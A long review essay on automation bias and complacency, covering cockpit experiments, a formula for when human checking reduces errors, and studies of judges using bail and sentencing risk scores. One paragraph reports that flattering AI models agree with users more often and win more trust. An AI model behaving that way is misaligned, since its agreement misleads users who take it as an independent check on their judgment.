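The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, and that operators will not watch a system closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

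Supervision also depends on skills that people lose under automation. Operators learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results of their actions. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the knowledge of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire it. Similarly, a clerk who has only seen filings already sorted by software may not know what an unsorted batch looks like.

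Bainbridge's most serious irony is that an organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If human judgment was inadequate for the decision, the operator has no good basis for rejecting the machine's answer. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task".

A judge with a risk score cannot recalculate the statistical relationship between nine answers and missed hearings, but she can still check the facts that went into the score and consider those it left out.

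### Steady and changing reliability

In two experiments with 40 people, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. The first experiment appears to be one with 24 adults that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

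The participants flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the software corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key.

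For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some and 9 for others. For the other half, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks, and the researchers switched the software off for the last two.

People using software whose reliability varied were soon detecting more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Detection stayed low among people using software with constant reliability, and the gap widened over the session. After the software stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. The 1993 paper found that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. It also found that people detected missed faults very efficiently under either pattern of reliability when watching the gauges was their only task.

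The level of reliability made no detectable difference. People whose software missed seven faults in every block were about as inattentive as those whose software missed two. In this experiment, therefore, people were inattentive more because the software behaved predictably than because it was usually right. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected this because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and that repetition reinforces that view.

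If the groups were equal in size, however, only six people worked at each constant level of reliability, too few to rule out a moderate effect of that level. The researchers had also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, while warning them that the software could fail. Some of the neglect was therefore obedience, but this cannot explain the gap between the groups, since both received the same instructions.

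### Missed events and wrong instructions

People who become complacent about gauges make errors of omission. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied errors of commission as well, using a computer aid that also told people what to do. The detailed figures come from *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA.

Eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

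Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the instruments would have shown that they were wrong. The middle row of the table comes from subtracting the published averages.

| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
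|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed or misled | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid did better only on the twelve events where it failed, although the abstract of the 1999 paper reports in general terms that they out-performed those with it. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, because they gave about eleven more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on about 20 events, this advantage would have disappeared.

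Professionals make such errors too. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots who used it did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

### Separating the causes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brings together research on complacency and automation bias and treats the two as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. Someone busy with the joystick may never look at the gauge, and even someone who looks may take in very little, like Bainbridge's operators copying numbers into a log.

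Parasuraman and Manzey also distinguished between tools that alert people and tools that recommend an action. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, apply this distinction to public officials. People who wait for alerts can miss problems the tool doesn't flag (errors of omission), while people who are given recommendations can follow wrong ones (errors of commission). In court, filing-review software mostly creates a risk of omission, and a suggested bail decision creates a risk of commission.

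Inattention only partly explains why people stop checking. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that when people do worse with automation, the cause may be a more complicated response to uncertainty rather than "complacency", which often seems the natural explanation. This response varies with the case, the person and the design of the tool. People stop checking for at least five distinct reasons.

The 1993 experiments give the clearest evidence that competing tasks lead people to stop checking, since complacency disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. But Kazim and Tomlinson cite a later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found automation bias in people with a single task, particularly where checking the tool was complicated. The two findings are compatible. Looking at a gauge takes a moment, so people did it when they had nothing else to do. A judge with no other work might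 still not reread a long file.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if they have formed no opinion of the machine. In the clock test, people missed signals although they had no automated assistant to trust. The software in the cockpit experiments was not very reliable by comparison with a good modern tool, since even the better version missed a fault every five minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance when software that is right 99 per cent of the time fails.

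Kazim and Tomlinson describe research showing that people often begin by trusting a machine, but may come to distrust even a reliable one when they see it make errors. If someone explains why the errors occur, people rely on the machine more, sometimes more than it deserves. Trust does not fully explain why people stop checking. Skitka's students failed to check their aid even though they underestimated it, thinking that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent.

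Beliefs about the machine may matter most when the evidence is easy to see. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's earlier work, when all the relevant facts were easy to access, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. When people had to search for the facts, attention and effort mattered more. A judge who has the correct criminal record open and follows the score anyway may therefore need a different remedy from one who never opened it.

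People may check a machine less when they feel that responsibility is shared, whether with the machine or with other people. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges missed more events that it did not announce and followed more of its wrong instructions. This is only a correlation, and the students answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so some may have been explaining their own performance. Skitka's second experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind. But the second person also had to work on 75 multiplication problems, so the experiment did not test a colleague whose only job was to check. In San Francisco, an assessor, a prosecutor and a judge could all have compared the ninth answer with the man's record, and each could have assumed that someone else had.

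The effort of checking differs from overload, although the two often occur together. An attorney may have enough time to search a 55-page file and still decide that another search is not worth the trouble. Kazim and Tomlinson add that too little work can increase reliance on the machine, because people stop putting effort into an undemanding task. Higher stakes reduce reliance, at least for errors of omission, because people examine the output more closely.

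These causes call for different responses. Giving a magistrate fewer cases per hour would help if she has too many tasks, but would do little if she thinks the software is better than she is. Training can reduce some errors, although the 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. When Skitka taught students specifically about the two kinds of error, they followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

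### Do the old findings apply to current AI?

Unlike a cockpit aid, which gives a short instruction that is right or wrong, a language model gives reasons in fluent prose, and a careful reader may accept those reasons instead of looking for evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers supervising AI agents assumed that an agent would do what its written plan described and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests.

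The programmers' shortcut resembles the old errors of omission, except that the programmers relied on a passed test instead of a green "OK" light. The response to fluent prose is newer, because the cockpit software looked the same whether it was right or wrong but did nothing to persuade anyone. The same paper reports that flattering AI models agree with users more often than people would, and that users trust those models more. A judge whose assistant readily agrees with her provisional view may mistake its agreement for an independent check.

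The strongest experimental evidence from 2026 relevant to courts is less worrying. The law students in the Los Angeles trial caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Its answers were quick to check, so this result fits the explanation based on effort. Citations may therefore help people who use them to look something up, even if merely seeing citations misleads others.

The trial with law students was a weaker test of complacency than the cockpit research. Complacency appeared within about 20 minutes in the cockpit, but the students had no other tasks competing for their attention, and a dozen cases gave them little chance to learn that checking seldom finds an error.

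Experience may also explain why some studies of officials find no automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments from 2020 and 2021, in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction of a teacher's performance when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. In the third experiment, held shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authorities' use of an algorithm, civil servants followed the algorithm less. The researchers suggested that many participants had little experience of algorithms that work well. Court staff and judges may be sceptical of a new tool at first and complacent later, although these experiments did not follow anyone for long enough to observe such a change.

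### When checking less makes sense

A person who checks a tool less may be using her time well if the tool is nearly always right. A judge who spent an hour confirming every birth date would have less time for the evidence. The stricter criterion in the clock test could also be sensible, since an ambiguous movement probably isn't a signal when signals are rare.

But a sensible division of attention does not explain the cockpit results very well. People dividing their attention sensibly would have watched the least reliable software most closely, but participants showed no detectable difference of this kind. The constant group also gained nothing from watching the gauges less, since it did no better on the joystick and fuel tasks than the group that watched them more closely. Skitka's students likewise tracked their target no better with the aid than without it.

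A person can reasonably be said to check too little when, given the information available beforehand, one more check could be expected to prevent more harm than it causes, counting the time it takes. By this standard, neither a missed error nor a month without known errors proves whether someone checked enough. The standard leaves out what a court may owe the person concerned. A defendant could reasonably object to a judge who never read his file, even if reading it was unlikely to change the result.

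### An illustrative calculation

Checking can cause harm as well as prevent it, because the checker may overturn a correct output. For a tool that makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a filing meets a legal requirement, let e be the share of its outputs that are wrong and s the share of cases that someone checks. Let d be the chance that a check corrects a wrong output, and f the chance that it overturns a correct one.

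A wrong output survives unless someone checks it and corrects it, which leaves e(1 − s·d). A correct output becomes an error if someone checks it and overturns it, which adds (1 − e)·s·f. Together they give:

remaining error = e(1 − s·d) + (1 − e)·s·f

The table uses invented values, d = 0.6 and f = 0.04, and shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| Tool's error rate | Share checked | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors remaining |
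|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0 | 0 | 200 (20%) |
| 20% | Half | 60 | 16 | 156 (15.6%) |
| 20% | All | 120 | 32 | 112 (11.2%) |
| 5% | None | 0 | 0 | 50 (5%) |
| 5% | Half | 15 | 19 | 54 (5.4%) |
| 5% | All | 30 | 38 | 58 (5.8%) |

Checking the worse tool helps, so halving the number of checks loses half the benefit. The same reviewer, with the same skill, makes the better tool's results worse. That tool produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even her rare mistakes about correct outputs outnumber her corrections.

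Rearranging the formula shows where the balance tips:

remaining error = e − s[e·d − (1 − e)·f]

Checking reduces errors only if the part in square brackets is positive, which means that e·d > (1 − e)·f. With these values, the tool's error rate must be above 6.25 per cent. The condition also quantifies Bainbridge's irony. If a tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overturn a correct one, and this rises to 99 times if the tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

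Skitka's students made errors on 11.3 per cent of events, barely fewer than the 12 per cent they would have made by obeying the aid every time. The aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, and the students responded correctly to about 47 per cent of those. They responded wrongly to about 6 per cent of the events on which the aid was right, though some of those errors were probably missed button presses rather than rejected advice.

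Judges may still have reason to check good tools, because f depends heavily on what they are checking. If the question is whether a rap sheet shows a 90-day sentence, f is small because a reviewer will seldom overturn a correct answer, so checking is worthwhile even when errors are rare. If the question is whether a low-risk defendant will come to court, f could be large, since judges tend to overreact to the current charge. An individual risk estimate is also not right or wrong in the way a date is. To apply the formula to one, a court would first have to turn the estimate into a yes-or-no prediction, and it would still face the selective labels problem.

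Which cases a reviewer checks matters as well as how many. Suppose the tool with the 5 per cent error rate makes 32 of its 50 errors in 100 unusual filings and the other 18 in 900 routine ones. If the reviewer checks only the unusual filings, about 34 errors remain across all 1,000, compared with 50 if she checks nothing and 58 if she checks everything. The court can choose cases this way only if it knows where the tool is weak, and to find out it has to check some routine cases too, even when those checks are unlikely to correct anything.

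The formula also counts every error equally, which a court should not do. Wrongly rejecting a valid debt claim may force the company to file again, whereas granting a claim filed after the deadline may leave someone paying a debt the court should not have enforced. If the second kind of error is ten times as harmful, the 30 corrections in the last row easily outweigh the 38 mistakes.

How often reviewers correct wrong outputs and overturn correct ones can change with experience. A reviewer who needs stronger evidence before overriding the tool will correct fewer wrong outputs but also overturn fewer correct ones, which may suit a very reliable tool. A tired reviewer who can no longer tell wrong outputs from correct ones will catch fewer errors but still overturn as many correct outputs as before.

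### A judge's work and a gauge-watcher's

Like the cockpit participants, a bail judge has other things to attend to, including the lawyers and the defendant. The tool's reports look the same whether or not they contain a mistake, and most contain none that matters. But the judge gets poorer feedback. The participants saw the pointer return to the centre as soon as they corrected a fault. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but she cannot learn whether a detained one would have come to court.

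The differences are just as important. A double step on the clock vanished in a moment, while a criminal record stays in front of the judge. She has to decide each case, so her attention can't lapse in quite the way an observer's can between signals. New defendants and arguments also interrupt the monotony. But checking may be harder in court, because the cockpit instruments were always accurate, while a court record may be as wrong as the score.

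Research on complicated displays does not clearly show which of these features matters most. According to the National Academies chapter, the performance of people who watched three displays at once in one experiment began to decline from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched as many as 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. A judge's attention might therefore be poor without getting worse over the day, and a court that looked only for afternoon lapses would miss the problem.

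The clearest difference between a contested hearing and Mackworth's clock test is that the hearing includes people with a reason to look for mistakes. Mackworth's observers had nobody to tell them when they missed a double movement of the pointer. A defence lawyer who reads the score sheet can point out an error to even a tired judge. When a defendant never responds to a debt claim, nobody does this, so the attorney reviewing the request works in conditions much closer to the clock test than a bail judge does.

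## Do judges follow risk scores, ignore them or use them selectively?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. Laboratory research might lead one to expect judges to rely on the scores too heavily. But a modest average effect can hide large differences between judges and between defendants, as it did in Kentucky and Virginia. In Pennsylvania, most of the judges who spoke to a researcher ignored the tool.

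### Kentucky adds advice to a score

When a judge sets money bail, the defendant must pay it before leaving jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) gives the example of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

From June 2011, a Kentucky law, House Bill 463, was meant to make such cases rarer. Court officers already scored defendants from 0 to 24 points on a twelve-question checklist. Within a day of the arrest, an officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided in a few minutes without seeing the defendant. The new law kept the scoring method but recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could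 override this by giving the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, studied the reform first, by comparing decisions before and after it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), she found that it changed the bail that judges set but raised releases only slightly, and that judges returned to their old habits over time. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report little or no effect on incarceration, with great variation between judges. Bail can change more than release does because defendants who can raise the money go home whether or not the judge requires it.

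It is hard to isolate the effect of the recommendation by comparing bail decisions before and after the law, because the law ran to about 150 pages and also told police to stop making arrests for many minor offences. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) excluded those offences and used high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as a comparison group. Bail for high-risk defendants hardly changed, while the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants with no money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

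Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, who had nearly the same score but different recommendations. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get no money bail than those with 14. Part of that gap came from other differences, since defendants with 13 points also had the milder label "moderate" and were less likely to have a felony record. Those differences had produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40 per cent on the 16 per cent rate for defendants with a score of 14.

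Even this might be too high, because the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges had already used the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. If the whole earlier jump of 6.5 points at the higher boundary came from the change in level, wider use of the levels would explain about 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation would still account for the other 4.6, an increase of nearly 30 per cent. Albright's final estimate is 30 to 40 per cent.

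### The gap between Black and white defendants

In an earlier draft of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of no money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with the same score received similar bail. Afterwards, white defendants did better at every score that qualified for the recommendation, while the two groups still fared alike at scores above the cut-off.

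If judges had followed the recommendation every time, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so full adherence would have removed nearly two-thirds of it. Before the law, the gap was only 1.4 points, but that was because judges required money bail from more than two-thirds of both groups. Under full adherence, about nine in ten defendants would have avoided it.

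Most of the racial difference in how judges responded to the advice came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating white and Black defendants with the same score differently. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose defendants were mostly white tended to follow the advice more than judges who saw more Black defendants.

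In an invented example, one judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants who qualify for the recommendation, and follows it for 60 per cent of each group. Another sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants who qualify, and follows it for 30 per cent of each. Neither judge treats the groups differently, but across both courts 48 per cent of white defendants and 36 per cent of Black defendants avoid money bail, so the court system as a whole follows the recommendation selectively.

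The result may still be harmful, because the judges may have been responding to who their defendants were. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect the recommendation to protect them less from criticism if a release goes wrong. Experience, contested elections and local crime rates did not explain the pattern, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether a county was rural. The 2025 version leaves the racial comparison out of its main text, so the comparison deserves somewhat less weight than the overall effect.

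*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) also found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed the advice more often. The most compliant judges released more than three times as many defendants as the least compliant. This fits the Kentucky calculation, although the more compliant judges may differ in other ways too.

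### A ticked box in Virginia

Virginia used its tool in sentencing, where judges consider more than risk. The state wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, partly to free beds for violent offenders serving longer terms. From July 2002, prosecutors or probation officers statewide scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose guidelines recommended jail or prison. People with a violent conviction were not eligible. If the score fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative could be probation or a similar penalty, or a shorter jail term for someone who faced prison.

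Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the tool but departed from its advice in systematic ways. In the working-paper version (2019), they report that judges diverted 44 per cent of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

That figure overstates the tool's influence, since judges would have diverted some of those people anyway. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared defendants just below the cut-off with defendants just above it, who had similar ages, records and offences. The tick had a clear but far from decisive effect. Defendants with one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months in their *Online Appendix*, against an average sentence of 10.7 months.

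The appendix also shows who received more or less than others with the same score. The table controls for the judge and the sentence the guidelines recommended, and it converts the published estimates into percentages.

| Defendants | Sentence compared with others at the same score |
|---|---|
| Young | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

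Judges' leniency toward young people conflicted with the tool, which added 13 points to the score for being under 30 but only nine for five or more past incarcerations. Young people do reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less to blame. In the working paper, introducing the tool raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

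The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend. They were 27 per cent longer with only the score held constant, and the guidelines and the choice of judge account for more than half of that difference. The remaining 12 per cent did not shrink when Stevenson and Doleac added a second estimate of risk that used race as a predictor, so differences in predictable risk are unlikely to explain it. The working paper found no clear change in racial disparities across the state as a whole, though they grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Full compliance might also have widened them slightly, so Kentucky's lesson about following the advice does not apply here.

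Prosecutors are partly responsible for all these patterns. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and in many of them the lawyers have already agreed on a sentence that the judge only has to approve. About 30 per cent of the cases that looked eligible had no score, and the state's sentencing commission said staff were less likely to prepare one when a plea deal fixed the sentence.

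Incarceration did not fall detectably, even though the tool could only recommend lighter sentences. Judges must have become harsher toward people without a recommendation, enough to cancel the leniency toward people with one. The change could still have reduced crime by shifting incarceration toward riskier people, but the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years did not fall detectably either.

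The 2019 paper also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and interprets this as a sign that they did not find them useful. Complacency would normally lead judges to rely on the tool more as they grew used to it. If the judges were losing interest, the tool's weak accuracy gave them some reason to. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the pair correctly about 58% of the time, and a much more complex program reached only 59%. Everyone the tool scored had committed a similar kind of offence, which makes people harder to tell apart.

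### The box that Pennsylvania's judges did not read

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool came into use in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered one. Activists, lawyers and academics had objected that it would reproduce racial bias, and the state's sentencing commission responded by removing the most disputed parts. An early version showed the judge a score and how it compared with other people's. The final version prints "Additional Information" on the sentencing form if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a background report, which can take 60 days or longer.

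For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Several called the tool "useless" or "worthless".

Most of the judges had settled habits about ordering background reports and did not want to change them. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and others almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, because in many counties they added little to what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A tool that prompts judges to order a report they don't value will have little effect, however accurate its predictions are.

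Other judges hardly knew the tool existed. One didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Training might not have solved the problem, since another judge had an online training session running in the background during the interview.

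A few objections were more considered. A low-risk defendant facing a short sentence could spend longer in jail waiting for a report than the sentence itself warranted. One judge refused to let someone "sit 8 more weeks in jail" because of a computer program. This judge had understood the recommendation and rejected it in the defendant's interest.

Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the tool than most, which makes their neglect of it more striking. Pruss also campaigns against such technology, which could have influenced the questions or the interpretation. But the commission's own figures show that judges ordered reports as often after the tool was introduced as before, which is consistent with the interviews.

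### Why judges depart from the advice

Psychologists usually explain algorithm aversion by a lack of confidence in algorithms, but Pruss is right that this explains little in Pennsylvania. Some judges there did doubt that a formula could capture a person's circumstances, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Four openly advocated it, and only one of those four regularly looked at this tool. Distrust may matter more where judges see an actual score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of bail judges, argues that a score which misrepresents risk can damage the legitimacy of the judge who uses it. A judge concerned about this might avoid relying on scores without being hostile to numbers.

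Fear of blame fits Kentucky better, since only a release can visibly turn out to have been a mistake. Albright's model of the judge's decision can be written in simplified form. The judge sets money bail when

pB > qD

Here p is the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again if released without payment, and B is the blame the judge would face for it. Similarly, q is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D is the burden on the judge of detaining someone. Suppose p is 15 per cent, B is 10, q is 50 per cent and D is 2. Then pB is 1.5, which exceeds qD at 1, so the judge demands money. If the legislature recommends release and so takes some of the blame, B might fall to 6. That would lower pB to 0.9, and the judge would ask for no money despite having the same opinion of the defendant.

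This would explain why advice changed decisions in Kentucky even when judges already knew the risk level. The advice also changed decisions about people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious. But other explanations fit these facts. Some judges may have thought they should do as the legislature asked, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give the officer a reason for disagreeing.

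Virginia provides separate evidence that concern about blame affects judges' decisions. The state had another tool, for sex offenders, which could only recommend raising the upper limit of the sentence. After the state introduced it, sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac think judges could cite the absence of a warning to defend a lenient sentence, and several judges had told them so. The same reasoning could explain why nonviolent offenders who were not recommended for diversion did worse, since a judge who diverted one of them had no recommendation to cite.

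Disagreement about the aims of sentencing best explains why judges were lenient toward young offenders. Judges departed from the score in the direction expected from their tradition, and they did so most where the score relied heavily on age. A judge may accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be unjust. This weakens the case for the large gains projected in simulations, because those gains partly depend on jailing people whom judges do not want to jail.

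Judges may depart from the advice because they have information that the tool lacks, such as the reason for a missed hearing. They may also ignore the advice because they know too little about it. Virginia's form gave only a tick or a blank, with the score on a later page and no probability of reoffending. One Pennsylvania judge wanted to see how the commission had derived the assessment, and another wanted the form simply to rate the risk as high, moderate or low. More information might have led these judges to use the tools more, or to reject them for better reasons.

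Bias is a plausible cause of the longer sentences for Black defendants in Virginia, but unrecorded differences, such as the quality of the defence lawyer or the terms of a plea, could also explain them. Even if judges were biased, they may have continued an older disparity that the tool failed to correct, rather than reacting to the score itself in a biased way. In Kentucky, the racial gap among people with the same score appeared only after the law, and it mostly reflected differences between judges. This finding does not rule out bias, since a judge who treats both groups alike in court may still be stricter with everyone because the county has more Black defendants.

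Inattention mattered most in Pennsylvania, where some judges could not say where the recommendation was. Inattention cannot explain much in Kentucky, because an officer was on the phone with the judge, who had to give a reason to disagree. Virginia falls between the two. The change at the cut-off shows that somebody was reading the tick, but a judge who kept to the ordinary guidelines could ignore it without writing an explanation.

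### Telling an ignored score from a rejected one

Override rates cannot distinguish a judge who never looks at the risk score from one who studies it and disagrees, because both may issue the same order. The judge who never looks may even agree with the tool more often, if her own habits happen to match its advice.

Varying the advice while keeping the case the same would help show whether judges use risk scores. Cases just above and below a cut-off are nearly alike but come with different advice, and researchers in Wisconsin varied the advice more directly by deciding at random whether the judge received a score. If decisions stay the same in every kind of case, judges are probably ignoring the tool. An average effect of zero doesn't show this, because opposite changes can cancel out. Judges in Virginia, for example, became more lenient toward some people and harsher toward others. A judge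 who changes nothing may also have read the score and learned nothing new from it.

Mistakes in the advice are more revealing. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences. The judges were paying attention to the advice, but at least some evidently had not checked the arithmetic. A court could search its own files for past scoring errors and see whether judges followed them.

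To check whether a judge considers a risk score, a court could ask her for a provisional decision before showing her the score and a final decision afterwards. A change between the two would show that the score influenced her. If nothing changed, she may still have considered it, so the court would need to look at her reasons. Software could also record whether she opened the page with the answers behind the score, although that would not prove she read it.

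The most useful reasons for overriding a score refer to something the score left out or got wrong. "Flight risk" is a poor reason in Kentucky, because the tool had already estimated the risk of missing court and the judge has not explained why that estimate was too low. "He missed the March hearing because he was in hospital" is much better, since a lawyer can check it against the hospital's records. A judge can still invent a good reason after making up her mind. But if she regularly overrides the score when facts like this are present, and accepts the advice when they are absent, she is probably reading both the score and the file.

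## Does a judge with a risk score decide better than either alone?

A judge who reads the score and the file can decide no better than with the file alone. To find out whether a score helps, researchers have to compare similar cases with and without it. They did this most directly in Dane County, Wisconsin, in the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect a judge's real decisions.

### A score in every second case

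Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which frees people in return for a signed promise to come back. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in order and prosecutors did not know which came next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

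In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal history.

The recommendation, either a signature bond or cash bail, came from a local formula that combined the PSA's results with other factors, such as the type of charge and how much risk the county would tolerate.

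The county enrolled cases from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses cover only 1,891 of them, about 40 per cent, so the final results could differ. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
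| PSA and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Agreement** | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched 70 per cent of the PSA's recommendations when the judge had not seen them. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 52 per cent of cases with the printout and 43 per cent without. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 11 per cent of cases with the printout and 15 per cent without.

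These two shifts cancelled out, so 705 people in each group received a signature bond. Someone looking only at the totals would conclude that the judge ignored the PSA.

### Counting errors that nobody saw

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. They count a false negative when the judge gives a signature bond to someone who is then arrested for a new crime, and a false positive when the judge sets cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for one on a signature bond. Only false negatives are on record, because no one can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

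Random assignment gets round part of it. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of these people received one, which makes them true negatives (TN), and the rest received cash bail, which makes them false positives (FP). Since TN + FP is the same in both groups, any rise in one must mean an equal fall in the other:

FP with PSA − FP without PSA = TN without PSA − TN with PSA

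The final version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) prints this with the sign reversed in one line, but the theorem that follows from it is correct. Imai and colleagues' counts for new arrests show how it works.

| Decision and result | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
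| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

True negatives were 0.7 percentage points higher with the PSA, which implies that false positives were 0.7 points lower, even though nobody can identify which people were false positives. False negatives were 1.1 points lower. By this simple comparison, the judge made slightly fewer errors with the PSA.

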